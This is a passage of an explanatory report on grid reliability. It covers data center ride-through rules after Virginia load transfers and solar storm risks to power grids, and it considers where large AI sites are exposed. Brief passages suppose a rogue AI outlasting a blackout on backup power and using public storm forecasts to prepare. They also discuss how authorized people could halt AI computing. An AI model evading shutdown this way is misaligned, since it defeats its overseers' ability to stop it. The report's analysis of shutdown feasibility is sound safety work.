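Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, blamed the data centers, calling them "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". A data center owner could fairly answer that the equipment protected the servers, as it was meant to. Utilities could also change how many times they try to reclose a faulted line, and NERC suggested in its review of the 2024 event that they consider data centers when choosing that number. Fewer attempts would cause fewer voltage sags, but would also leave more lines out of service after their faults had cleared. Regulators have mostly decided that the data centers should adapt.

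They had few rules to build on. When Zahedi and colleagues compared seven American utilities and grid operators in 2025, only one had published a full curve showing how far and for how long voltage must drop before a large customer may disconnect, and Texas had proposed one. Dominion asked large customers to stay connected through several reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, and its current rule specifies at least six. The July 2026 fault matched those conditions almost exactly, but 3,800 megawatts of load disconnected anyway. Wharton's slides do not show how many of those sites the rule covered. Either the rule left out most of that load, or many owners did not comply.

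Federal regulators began to act before the July event. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC and the interstate grid, ordered PJM to show whether its terms of service were adequate for very large customers. The commissioners were concerned that the terms included no ride-through requirement. On July 16, six days before the transfer, FERC issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). The order gave NERC until December 31, 2026 to file its first standards for computing loads, and until March 1, 2027 to file a plan for the next ones. NERC already planned to meet the December deadline, but the commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

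The first standards cover interconnection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection coordination and disturbance monitoring, but not ride-through (NERC, 2026). They also require data center owners to register, which brings those owners under NERC's authority for the first time. The threshold is 50 megawatts at a connection of 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. PJM expects NERC's minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027. A NERC working group has drafted a paper proposing the Texas rules as the baseline for those requirements, according to Henry in *Large Load Risk*.

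The threshold excludes small sites, but many small sites on one grid can disconnect together just as easily as a few big ones. The roughly 60 data centers that disconnected from the grid in July 2024 averaged only 25 megawatts each, though some belonged to larger campuses that would count as one site. The gap matters more because CBRE expects sites of 25 to 75 megawatts to take on much of the work of serving AI models.

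PJM wants to move faster than NERC. David Souder, who heads its system operations, called the present situation "unsustainable", the American Public Power Association reported in September. Under PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), a large site would have to stay connected for at least these times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
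|---|---|
| Above 120% | none |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | no limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The deepest sags in 2024 fall in the last row and lasted at most 66 milliseconds, about a quarter of the required time. So the limits are not extreme, and a site that met them would have stayed on the grid through any of those sags if it had occurred alone.

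A separate provision of the draft bars sites from transferring merely because they have counted a certain number of sags. A site whose equipment needs such a counter must still get through at least six sags in 90 seconds without transferring. The faults of 2024 and 2026 each caused six sags in a little over 80 seconds, so PJM evidently based the rule on them.

After a sag, a site would have two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier consumption. A battery UPS with suitable settings should manage that, but a rotary UPS that needs a person to switch it back would not. A training site whose chips lost power in the sag would also struggle, since Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a very large job can take up to 10 minutes. The proposed Irish rule allows only half a second.

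Existing sites would have until November 2027, or one year after they start operating if that is later. PJM could shorten this to 90 days for a site that was contributing to instability. Texas has been more lenient with existing sites. Its rules took effect in August 2026, but *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that the rules exempt sites that were running, or had permission to start, by November 14, 2025, and sites that had signed a connection agreement before then. Texas will not fully enforce the requirement for sags to between 50 and 80 percent until 2028. The first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, according to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper, whose company develops power infrastructure, takes this as proof that such rules need not slow construction. That conclusion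 is premature because the sites have not yet been through a serious fault.

Patel (2026) reported on December 2, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM had both submitted proposals to FERC in November. Under PJM's September draft, its rules would apply to new sites starting 61 days after filing, in January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a third fault like those of 2024 and 2026 could easily have the same result.

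### Data centers as a danger to the grid

None of the Virginia transfers caused a blackout, and the frequency never came close to a dangerous level in a grid as large as the Eastern Interconnection. The July peak was 60.092 hertz, and PJM's draft would have data centers run normally at anything up to 61.2. Local voltage is the more plausible danger. If a much larger transfer raised the voltage enough to disconnect power plants, each disconnection would push the voltage higher, as happened in Spain. PJM and Dominion have not published an estimate of how large a transfer would cause this.

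If it did happen, the data centers that started it would already be on their generators, and they would keep computing while the homes and hospitals around them lost grid power. The data centers that left the grid in July, which had been drawing 3,869 megawatts, would burn about 25 million liters of diesel a day, or more than 800 tanker loads, so most would probably stop within a few days as their stored fuel ran out. Some would stop much sooner because their transfer to backup power would fail. If 3 in 100 transfers fail, as in the earlier illustration of a site's backup chain, four or five of 150 data centers switching at once would lose power. Grid operators can't tell from their records whether any transfers failed in July, because a failed site and a site on generators look the same from outside.

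A blackout would be a poor way to stop a rogue AI, because the AI's computers would have hours or days of power left after the people trying to deal with it had lost theirs. A blackout is a better check on sites without backup power and on long training runs, which owners would pause to save fuel.

The transfers also matter for how authorized people could deliberately stop AI computing. If several gigawatts of chips halted together on command, the effect on the grid would be much like that of July 22, whether or not the sites had backup power. Idle chips still draw some electricity, so the sites' full load wouldn't disappear, but the drop could still be thousands of megawatts. Spreading the halt over several minutes, or warning the grid operator first, would reduce the risk. For comparison, Southern Company, whose territory includes most of Georgia, limits large customers to changes of 20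 megawatts a minute in normal operation. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to shut down.

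## How solar storms disturb power grids: the record from 1989 to 2024

One loose conductor set off the Virginia transfers of July 2026. A solar storm can disturb hundreds of lines and transformers across a continent within the same few minutes, so it is an obvious possible cause of correlated failures. In March 1989, a storm collapsed Québec's grid in about 90 seconds. The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in more than 20 years, but it caused no customer outages on the North American grid.

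### From the Sun to a transformer

A coronal mass ejection (CME) is a cloud of magnetized gas that erupts from the Sun, often together with a flare. The flare's light reaches Earth in about eight minutes, but the cloud takes from about 15 hours to several days. Its effect depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field. A southward field, opposite to Earth's where the two meet, links with Earth's field and lets much more energy into the space around Earth than a northward field does. *Geomagnetic Storms* (Roodman, 2015), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that a CME in August 1972 reached Earth in a record 14.6 hours but caused little disruption because its field pointed north.

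The energy drives electric currents about 100 kilometers above the ground, mostly in the ring around each magnetic pole where auroras appear. As these currents vary, they change the magnetic field at the surface. The changing magnetic field induces an electric field, called the geoelectric field, which is measured in volts per kilometer.

The geoelectric field drives current more easily through a power line than through rock. Engineers connect large transformers to the ground for safety, so a line, the transformers at its two ends and the earth below form a loop. The current in this loop is called a geomagnetically induced current (GIC). It varies over periods from about ten seconds to a few hours, which is so slow that it acts like a steady direct current in a transformer built for 60 cycles a second.

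A transformer passes power from one winding to another through an alternating magnetic flux in an iron core, and the core has little capacity to spare. GIC adds a constant flux in one direction, so once in every cycle the total exceeds what the iron can carry. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation. LaNeve, Oughton and colleagues (2025), in *Brace for Impact*, describe three ways it can cause a failure:

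- Flux spills out of the core and heats the windings and nearby steel, which can ruin the insulation.
- The transformer draws large pulses of extra current, which use up reactive power and pull the voltage down.
- The pulses contain harmonics, currents at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, which can make protective relays disconnect healthy equipment.

The second and third effects are worse together, because harmonics can trip the capacitors and similar devices that hold the voltage up. A solar storm therefore lowers the voltage at first, whereas in Spain and Virginia the voltage rose.

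### How much current flows

The voltage along a straight line in a uniform field is the field *E* times the length *L*, times the cosine of the angle *θ* between them. Dividing by the total resistance *R* of the loop gives the current:

*I* = *EL* cos *θ* / *R*.

If a field of 2 volts per kilometer points along a 200-kilometer line and the total resistance is 4 ohms, the voltage is 2 × 200 = 400 volts and the current is 400 / 4 = 100 amperes. A line like this may operate at 500,000 volts, so 400 volts is tiny by comparison, but it can drive this current because the resistance is also tiny.

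The 100 amperes flow through the transformer's ground connection and divide among its three phases, about 33 amperes each. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites a NERC threshold of 75 amperes per phase, above which a transformer needs a heating study. The transformer in this example would reach that threshold at 4.5 volts per kilometer. A transformer does not necessarily fail at that level, and a smaller current can still damage it if the transformer is old or the current lasts.

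A longer line collects more voltage, but it also has more resistance. If 2 of the 4 ohms are in the line and the rest are in the transformers and ground connections, doubling the line to 400 kilometers gives 800 volts across 6 ohms, or 133 amperes rather than 200. Lines built for higher voltages have less resistance per kilometer, so they carry more GIC. In a real grid all the loops interact, so switching off one line can send more current through a transformer somewhere else. To calculate currents for Virginia, Verma and colleagues had to solve 4,586 lines and 2,624 substations as one circuit.

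High latitudes are usually more exposed because they are closer to the auroral currents, although the auroral ring spreads toward the equator in a strong storm. The geoelectric field is also stronger over resistive rock. Currents induced in conductive ground produce a magnetic field that cancels much of the change that caused them, but in resistive rock the currents are too weak to do this. Virginia has resistive old crystalline rock in the Appalachians and conductive wet sediment near the coast. Verma and colleagues cite a survey of the northeastern United States in which the sites with the highest and the lowest 100-year geoelectric fields were both in Virginia. Knowing that a data center is in Northern Virginia is therefore not enough to judge its exposure, which depends on where the lines feeding it run.

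### Warning times

By Roodman's figures, the CME of 1859 took 17.6 hours to reach Earth and the one of October 2003 took 20.3. Forecasters can see an eruption at once, but *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm* (Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty in the arrival time at about 13 hours either way. Forecasters also can't reliably tell which way the cloud's magnetic field points until it reaches a spacecraft. The spacecraft they normally rely on are about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, only 1 percent of the way to the Sun.

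The storm of January 2026 shows how short that last warning is. The Sun erupted at about 18:00 universal time on January 18. *Characterizing the 'Martin Luther King' Event* (Sahade, Mac Cormack and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cloud reached the spacecraft Wind about 25 hours later, at around 19:00 on January 19. By 19:38 the storm was at G4, the second-highest level on the US government's five-step scale (Space Weather Prediction Center, *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Levels Reached 19 Jan, 2026*, 2026). The cloud had reached another spacecraft, Solar Orbiter, seven hours before Wind, but only because Solar Orbiter happened to be in the right place.

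Grid operators therefore get about a day's notice that a storm may be coming, and well under an hour's notice of how bad it will be. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely. Horne and colleagues want researchers to aim for a reliable forecast of severity two to three hours ahead.

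A day's warning is enough for a data center owner to top up the diesel tanks and for a developer to copy the latest model checkpoint to another continent. The forecasts are public, so a rogue AI with internet access would have the same warning.

### Québec, March 1989

Scientists often rank storms by the Dst index, which measures how far Earth's magnetic field weakens at low latitudes, in nanoteslas (nT). A more negative number means a stronger storm. The March 1989 storm reached −589 nT, still the lowest value since the index began in 1957.

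Québec's grid was vulnerable to the storm because Hydro-Québec, the province's utility, brought much of its power from dams near James Bay, over lines about 1,000 kilometers long that crossed very resistive rock. At about 2:45 a.m. on March 13, transformers saturated, and the resulting harmonics tripped seven compensators, the devices that steadied the voltage on those lines. Five lines from James Bay then disconnected. According to a company statement reproduced in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*, the grid lost 9,450 megawatts of generation when the load was 21,350 megawatts. It could not withstand losing 44 percent of its supply at once, and the rest of the grid collapsed within seconds.

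Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* reports that the grid collapsed in less than a minute, while Verma and colleagues report that it took about 90 seconds. Either way, operators had no time to step in. More than six million people lost power, and the blackout lasted over nine hours.

The Québec blackout was shorter than the Spanish one, and both were short because most of the equipment survived. Roodman counts two transformers permanently lost in Québec. Overvoltage, not slow heating by geomagnetically induced currents, damaged them when the grid broke apart. Heating did ruin a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, later in the same storm according to slides published by the National Academies.

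Geomagnetically induced current (GIC) depends on how fast the magnetic field changes in a given place. Roodman cites a peak of 479 nT per minute for Québec. The observatory at Brorfelde in Denmark recorded 1,994 nT per minute on the same day, but Denmark had no blackout like Québec's. Québec was probably more vulnerable because of its long lines, resistive rock and relays that tripped too easily.

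### Sweden and South Africa, October 2003

The storm of late October 2003 reached −383 nT. On October 30, a relay that was too sensitive to harmonics disconnected a line, cutting power to about 50,000 customers in and around Malmö, in southern Sweden, for 20 to 50 minutes. The failure began much as Québec's had but stayed local because the grid around Malmö was otherwise intact.

South Africa's case is more worrying but much less certain. Davis (2024), in *Why didn't data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, states as fact that the storm permanently damaged more than a dozen high-voltage transformers there. That is incompatible with Roodman's account, in which the storms of 1982, 1989 and 2003 together took only a few out of commission.

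Counts of the South African transformers lost to the storm differ because the transformers failed over the following weeks and months, not during the storm itself. Overheated insulation releases gases into a transformer's oil, and engineers who blame the storm point to gas levels that rose after it. But ordinary aging and corrosive oil also slowly destroy windings and release gas, so the timing suggests that the storm was the cause but doesn't prove it. The storm may well have caused some transformers that were already weak to fail. The figure of "more than a dozen" is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

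If even part of the damage was real, latitude gives less protection than people tend to assume, because South Africa is far from the auroral zone. It would also mean that an owner can't declare a transformer safe the morning after a storm.

### May 2024

Five CMEs reached Earth one after another from May 10, 2024. Horne and colleagues note that none of the eruptions was especially severe alone, but together they drove the Dst index to −412 nT, making this the sixth-strongest storm since 1957. A storm this strong occurs about once every 12.5 years. The 2024 storm reached G5, the highest category on the scale, but was near the lower end of that category, which has no upper limit.

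The UK's Met Office issued a briefing at 11:17 universal time on May 10, and instruments in Devon registered the storm's first arrival at 17:07. Operators therefore had nearly six hours to prepare, which they mostly used to build up spare capacity. New York's grid operator put lines back into service, postponed maintenance, held power flows to 90 percent of their limits and kept extra generators running to support the voltage (NYISO, 2024). Britain's operator also suspended maintenance and called for more generation.

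New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, went further by disconnecting lines it had chosen in advance with university researchers, to keep GIC away from the most exposed transformers. No customer lost supply, and the highest current Transpower then measured was about 113 amperes, at a transformer in Dunedin. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) estimates that it would otherwise have been about 200 amperes.

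In North America, GIC passed 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, close to the value in the worked example above. Olson (2026), in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*, a presentation of NERC's review, calls these the highest peaks in a database that goes back to 2013. Grid owners reported only five equipment events, none of them a destroyed transformer. Voltage-support equipment went out of service in the Southeast and the Mid-Atlantic, as did overvoltage protection in the Midwest. In the Northeast, one generator shut down and operators reduced the output of another.

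Davis writes that Uptime interviewed data center operators after the storm and found no evidence of disruption. She credits this to the grid operators' preparations, the sites' own backup power and some luck. The wiring inside a data center is too short to pick up much voltage, so a storm affects the servers mainly through the grid. If the grid stays up but its current carries harmonics, the most common type of UPS can filter them out up to a limit, beyond which the site switches to its generators.

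GPUs without a UPS, like those at Microsoft's site near Atlanta, have no such filter. None of today's five largest AI sites, including that one, was running in May 2024, so the storm provides little evidence of how they would behave.

### Storms in 2025 and 2026

No storm since then has matched May 2024. The index fell to −212 nT on January 1, 2025, according to *Web application for retrospective geomagnetic storm detection, main phase analysis* (2026), and to −214 nT on November 12, 2025, according to *Multi-instrument constraints on a hemispherically asymmetric positive ionospheric storm* (2026). Transpower disconnected South Island lines as a precaution in both storms, without affecting customers. Olson had no reports of storm-related equipment outages in North America for 2025.

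The January 2026 storm, which stayed at G4 for about 15 hours (*Continued activity of the 25th cycle*, 2026), may have caused a small blackout. At about 8:30 a.m. local time on January 20, four major lines tripped in western Victoria, Australia. Powercor's *Space weather being investigated for outages Tuesday 20 January* (2026) reports that 7,937 customers lost power and that controllers restored it within 30 minutes.

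All four lines tripped at the same moment, at 21:30 universal time on January 19, within minutes of the sharpest magnetic dip at a research station in Armenia. The timing suggests a shared cause, but that could have been an ordinary network fault rather than the storm. The company had not confirmed a link to the storm when Space Australia's *The Earthly Impacts of Solar Storms* (2026) appeared in March.

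### What the lack of damage in 2024 can show

The May 2024 storm provides fairly good evidence about transformers because it exposed a great many of them at once. Roodman cites a count of 2,146 high-voltage transformers in the United States. If a storm of this strength destroyed more than about 1 in 700, at least one loss would very likely have turned up. Olson was also speaking almost two years after the storm, by which time slow damage like that seen in South Africa should mostly have appeared. However, many of those transformers carried little GIC in 2024, so their survival is much weaker evidence about currents several times as large.

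The evidence about blackouts is far weaker because each storm tests a grid only once, and a grid with a 50 percent chance of collapsing would still survive half the time. The October 2003 storm blacked out part of Sweden, even though it was slightly weaker than the May 2024 storm on the Dst index.

The harm also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the storm's strength. If a storm used up 60 percent of a grid's spare voltage support, customers would notice nothing. A storm twice as strong would need 120 percent, and the voltage could collapse. Horne and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much GIC the British grid can safely take, and that England and Wales have no instruments to measure GIC.

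Figures from New Zealand best show how much worse a once-in-a-century storm could be than the 2024 storm. Horne and colleagues cite a model in which a once-in-a-century storm drives as much as 605 amperes through one transformer there if operators do nothing. That is about three times the 200 amperes modeled for 2024, also without line switching. If switching lines reduced the current by the same proportion as in 2024, about 340 amperes would remain, three times what the Dunedin transformer actually carried that year.

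Roodman finds the longer record reassuring because modern grids have survived several large storms with few lasting losses. He also concedes that large storms happen only about once a decade, too rarely to support confident claims about the most extreme ones. Both points seem right. The May 2024 storm gives us good reason to doubt that every G5 storm causes disaster, but we can't reliably predict from it what a much stronger storm would do.

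Data centers also draw much more power now than in May 2024, and no storm has yet tested a grid with that much data center load. The Virginia transfers showed how much of this load one faulty line can disconnect. In a severe solar storm, several lines might trip while the voltage was already low. Losing some data center load would at first help a grid short of reactive power, but losing thousands of megawatts at once could push the voltage too high before operators could react.

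## What a repeat of the 1859 solar storm would do

On September 1, 1859, the English astronomer Richard Carrington saw an intense solar flare. A coronal mass ejection reached Earth 17.6 hours later and set off the storm that scientists still use as the benchmark for extreme space weather. It did little lasting harm, because telegraphs were the only large electrical networks of the time. A storm about as strong would now strike power grids that span continents. Forecasts for the United States range from a blackout of hours or days to the loss of hundreds of large transformers, with some regions short of power for years.

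### How strong the 1859 storm was

In 1859, telegraph operators reported electric shocks and burning paper, and some found their equipment worked with the batteries disconnected, according to Astronomy's *A solar storm the size of the Carrington Event could knock out* (2022). People saw auroras as far south as San Salvador and, in the southern hemisphere, as far north as Santiago. These reports show how far the auroral currents spread, but they are a poor guide to how a similar storm would affect a modern grid.

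Few instruments captured the storm's peak, and some magnetometers went off scale. The most useful surviving record comes from Colaba, in Mumbai. *Comparison of the modelled geoelectric fields of the Carrington and Halloween storms* (Viljanen, 2026) describes a fall of about 1,600 nT in the horizontal magnetic field there over two hours, then a rise of about 1,250 nT in 20 minutes. The Dst index averages several observatories over an hour, so it smooths out a brief dip at one station. Roodman uses a Dst estimate of −850 nT for 1859, compared with −589 nT for March 1989. Physicists still dispute what caused the dip at Colaba and how well it represents the whole storm.

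In 1859, the aurora was visible down to a magnetic latitude of 23 degrees, compared with 29 degrees in March 1989, and the flare was about 29 percent stronger than one in November 2003. Roodman concludes that the 1859 storm was at most about twice as strong as the biggest storms of recent decades.

Estimates of the geoelectric field, which is what power grids respond to, differ much more. *Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a US Geological Survey (USGS) study, combined magnetic records of 40 storms with measurements of the ground at 1,616 sites and found that an 1859-class storm would induce fields 55 percent stronger than those of March 1989. Viljanen used a physics simulation of the 1859 storm to calculate the fields in Finland and Scandinavia. They averaged 6.7 times those of October 2003, with the ratio ranging from 1.4 to 20.4 depending on location.

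Part of the gap comes from how each study was set up. The October 2003 storm was weaker than the March 1989 storm on the Dst index. Viljanen also moved the most intense part of the simulated storm onto the region under study, so the result shows what could happen to the worst-hit region rather than a typical one. The simulation matches the record from Colaba but not the partial records from elsewhere, and its solar wind builds up over two hours, whereas in a typical severe storm it arrives with a shock. The USGS estimate is probably the better guide for most places, but it extrapolates from weaker storms and could be much too low if the most extreme storms work differently.

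On July 23, 2012, an eruption of this size left the far side of the Sun and struck STEREO-A, a NASA spacecraft travelling about four months ahead of Earth in its orbit. The coronal mass ejection covered the distance in about 18 hours, almost the same time as in 1859. Roodman reports one team's estimate that, if it had hit Earth, it would have driven the Dst index to between −480 and −1,182 nT, depending on how Earth's magnetic field was tilted at the time. The same team's later simulations suggested geoelectric fields similar to those of March 1989 or October 2003, or slightly larger. The near miss is good evidence that the Sun still produces such eruptions, but it does not show that this one would have been a catastrophe.

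### The odds of another

If storms arrive at random, at an average rate of one every *R* years, the chance of at least one in a period of *T* years is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*T*/*R*).

The term exp(−*T*/*R*) is the chance that no storm comes. For a return period of 150 years and a period of 10 years, this gives

*P* = 1 − exp(−10/150) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6 percent a decade. Over 20 years, a plausible working life for a data center building, the chance is about one in eight. Under this formula a storm can never be "overdue", because a long quiet spell doesn't change the odds for the next decade.

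*R* is hard to estimate. The 150-year figure comes from *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's that used old descriptions of auroras. Chronicles from the Middle East describe five displays on the scale of 1859 between 817 and 1570, or one every 151 years. Records from East Asia contain two intense storms in about 500 years. Lloyd's settled on 150 years, with a reasonable range of 100 to 250. Such storms would be more common than this if records have been lost, and rarer if descriptions of other lights in the sky were mistaken for auroras.

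The other approach is to fit a curve to modern storms and extend it to strengths that nobody has measured. The physicist Pete Riley did this in 2012 and estimated the chance of a storm like that of 1859 at about 12 percent per decade, which newspapers widely repeated. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) tried two curves. Under a power law, storms become rarer by the same factor each time their strength doubles, while under a lognormal curve that factor grows with each doubling, so the strongest storms are much rarer. Both curves can fit reasonably well where data are plentiful and still give different odds for a storm as strong as the one in 1859.

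| Estimate | Return period (years) | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and Love, power law | 92 | 10.3% |
| Lloyd's, aurora reports | 150 | 6.4% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 328 | 3.0% |

The formula above converts between each chance and its return period. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from 0.9 to 18.7 percent for the power law and from 0.6 to 9.0 percent for the lognormal curve. Riley and Love add that the estimates could be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

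The estimated chance of a repeat also depends on which storms count as one. Viljanen describes the storms of February 1872 and May 1921 as comparable to 1859. If both count, there have been two repeats in 167 years, which implies a return period of about 84 years and an 11 percent chance per decade. If neither counts, there have been no repeats, which would happen about a third of the time even if the true return period were 150 years. The historical count is therefore consistent with every row of the table, and anything from 3 to 10 percent a decade is defensible.

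A data center owner who prepares only for a repeat of 1859 would be ignoring a much more likely danger, a storm somewhat stronger than the one that blacked out Québec in March 1989. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, estimates the chance of a storm more intense than the 1989 one at 24.6 percent per solar cycle of about 11 years, or roughly 23 percent a decade.

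### Would the transformers survive?

Much of the fear of a years-long blackout goes back to *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (Kappenman, 2010), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to Roodman, it found that a once-in-a-century storm would put 365 of 2,146 high-voltage transformers at risk of permanent damage, in regions where 130 million people live. An associated estimate was that the storm would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and that full recovery would take 4 to 10 years. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021), a review of such studies, notes that people widely quoted the cost and recovery figures despite little evidence for them.

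The forecast is based on a very strong storm. Kappenman assumed that the magnetic field would change by 4,800 nT per minute across a band about 350 miles wide in the eastern United States, and by half as much farther west. The eastern figure is about ten times the 479 nT per minute that Kappenman gives for Québec in 1989.

Roodman traced the 4,800 figure to a report that a Swedish telegraph line had experienced 20 volts per kilometer in May 1921. The report originated with David Stenquist, a telegraph engineer who estimated the field from which wires had melted. Copper wires of 2.5 ohms per kilometer had melted, which took more than 2.5 amperes, so the field must have exceeded 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 6.3 volts per kilometer. Safety devices on iron lines of 8 ohms per kilometer had not melted, so the field must have stayed below 2.5 × 8 = 20. Stenquist settled on about 10. Later authors turned this into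 a range of 6.3 to 20, and then quoted only the 20, which Stenquist had explicitly ruled out. By Kappenman's own conversion, 10 volts per kilometer corresponds to about 2,500 nT per minute.

Roodman also objects that Kappenman compared an isolated peak in 1921 with 479, a value typical of a wide area in 1989. Isolated peaks in modern storms have been much higher, such as 1,994 in Denmark in March 1989 and 2,688 at an observatory in Sweden in July 1982. Judged by isolated peaks, the 1921 storm may have been no worse than these.

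This criticism seems to refute Kappenman's method, but later work makes his number more plausible. The simulation that Viljanen used peaks at 5,044 nT per minute. The simulated rate of change exceeds the modern record somewhere along about half of all meridians in the northern hemisphere, and one of the most intense areas is the size of a continent. The simulation has the flaws described earlier, so it can't confirm Kappenman's scenario, but it does make the lack of any such measurement since 1859 less reassuring than Roodman could reasonably have thought in 2015.

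Even if the estimate of the storm's strength were correct, the number of transformers that would fail would remain uncertain. The US government asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises it on security, to check Kappenman's worst case. JASON's *Impacts of Severe Space Weather on the Electric Grid* (2011) found it unconvincing and objected that its proprietary methods were unsuitable for deciding national policy. JASON still thought severe damage was possible, because American utilities had done little to protect their equipment and nobody had done a rigorous risk assessment.

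NERC's *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) concluded that a voltage collapse like Québec's was far more likely than the failure of many transformers. Operators could restore a collapsed grid within hours or days, whereas replacing transformers could take months. NERC expected damage mainly to older transformers of certain designs and to those near the end of their lives.

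Some experts thought this too optimistic. According to Power Magazine, Peter Vincent Pry, who led a group concerned with electromagnetic threats, testified in April 2012 that other studies pointed to widespread damage and blackouts lasting months or years. John Houston, an executive at the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, warned against complacency and said that even voltage collapse would be bad. *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the severity of the risk was still unclear.

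A quick grid collapse makes widespread transformer damage less likely. A transformer overheats when the storm's current combines with the grid's own alternating current, and the heat takes time to build up. If the grid collapses in the first minutes, the alternating current stops and so does most of the heating. Québec's quick collapse probably protected some of its transformers, although overvoltage ruined two. Damage would be worst if the grid stayed up through many hours of strong current, but a storm strong enough to ruin hundreds of transformers would probably black out the grid first.

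### Estimates of people and cost

Lloyd's expected an 1859-class storm to leave 20 million to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. Its model included the heating of individual transformers but not voltage collapse, so it could overstate the damage to transformers and miss many shorter blackouts.

The cost figures are less convincing than the engineering. Lloyd's took the hourly cost of power interruptions from an older study and assumed that the cost grows in proportion to the length of the outage. That is doubtful for outages lasting months, because some businesses would buy generators or move and others would close for good. The low estimate of $600 billion must also include blackouts much longer than 16 days, since 20 million Americans losing all their economic output for that long would have cost roughly $50 billion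 in 2013.

In 2017 a team led by Oughton estimated the cost per day instead. The team drew four possible blackout zones, covering 8 to 66 percent of the US population, and calculated daily domestic losses of $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion. Only about half of these losses fell inside the blackout zones, because firms elsewhere lost suppliers and customers. The study shows how losses spread, but it assumed the blackouts instead of deriving them from a model of the grid. Oughton's later review describes the largest zone as highly improbable.

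*Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) models the effects of solar storms on 10,464 substations and 16,256 power lines. In this model, a once-in-a-century storm would cut off power to about 4.1 million people and cost $1.45 billion a day, rising to 5.7 million people and $2.04 billion a day for a once-in-250-years storm.

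| Study | People without power | Duration | Source of the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappenman | regions with 130 million | 4–10 years to full recovery | damaged transformers |
| Lloyd's | 20–40 million | 16 days to 2 years | overheated transformers |
| Oughton's team, 2017 | 8–66% of Americans | cost per day only | assumed zones |
| Oughton and colleagues, 250-year storm | 5.7 million | cost per day only | overheated transformers |

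The 2017 study implies a loss of about $200 to $240 a day per person affected, and the newer model implies about $360. The totals therefore differ mainly because the studies have different estimates of how many people lose power and for how long.

Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they leave out voltage collapse, cascading failures and repair costs. That is probably right for the number of people who lose power, but it's less clear for transformers, because the model exposes every site to its worst field at the same time, which no real storm would do. The model also counts a substation as failed if its protective equipment merely trips, even though the substation could be back within hours.

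For the May 2024 storm, the correlation between the model's estimates and measurements from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, ranged from 0.02 at one location to 0.70 at another. At the worst location, guessing the average current would have been much more accurate. The model may be good enough to identify vulnerable regions, but it is not reliable enough to predict whether a particular data center's substation would fail.

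### Which AI sites are exposed

The strongest fields in the USGS study are in the East and Midwest, where they would exceed 5 volts per kilometer at many places. A uniform field that strong would require a heating study for the transformer in the earlier worked example. Real fields vary along a line, so a high peak at one site can matter less than a moderate field over a long distance.

Two of the five largest AI sites are in the Midwest: Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. Together they have about 1,700 megawatts of IT power, or 11 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks. Adding Colossus 2 in Memphis and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which are farther south but on the same power grid, the Eastern Interconnection, raises the share to 23 percent.

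AI computing's exposure to such a storm may well rise. Oughton and colleagues find their main hotspots, where a substation has more than a 50 percent chance of failing, in Wisconsin, Minnesota, the Upper Midwest and the coastal Northeast. Microsoft is building its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and Epoch AI expects it to be nearly twice the size of today's largest site by 2028. Microsoft therefore has good reason to study the lines that feed Fairwater, although the hotspot map does not show that the site will lose power.

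Northern Virginia is harder to judge. Love and colleagues' estimates for the state range from 0.05 to 30.30 volts per kilometer, and the highest has a 68 percent confidence interval of 19.44 to 47.20. Space Weather Archive's *Rocks and Soil Electrified by the May 10th Superstorm* quotes Love's estimates of over 10 volts per kilometer in Virginia in May 2024 and almost 22 in March 1989. Neither storm caused a blackout there like Québec's, but Lloyd's reports that the 1989 storm came close to causing a cascading collapse in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. With fields 55 percent stronger, that collapse could plausibly happen.

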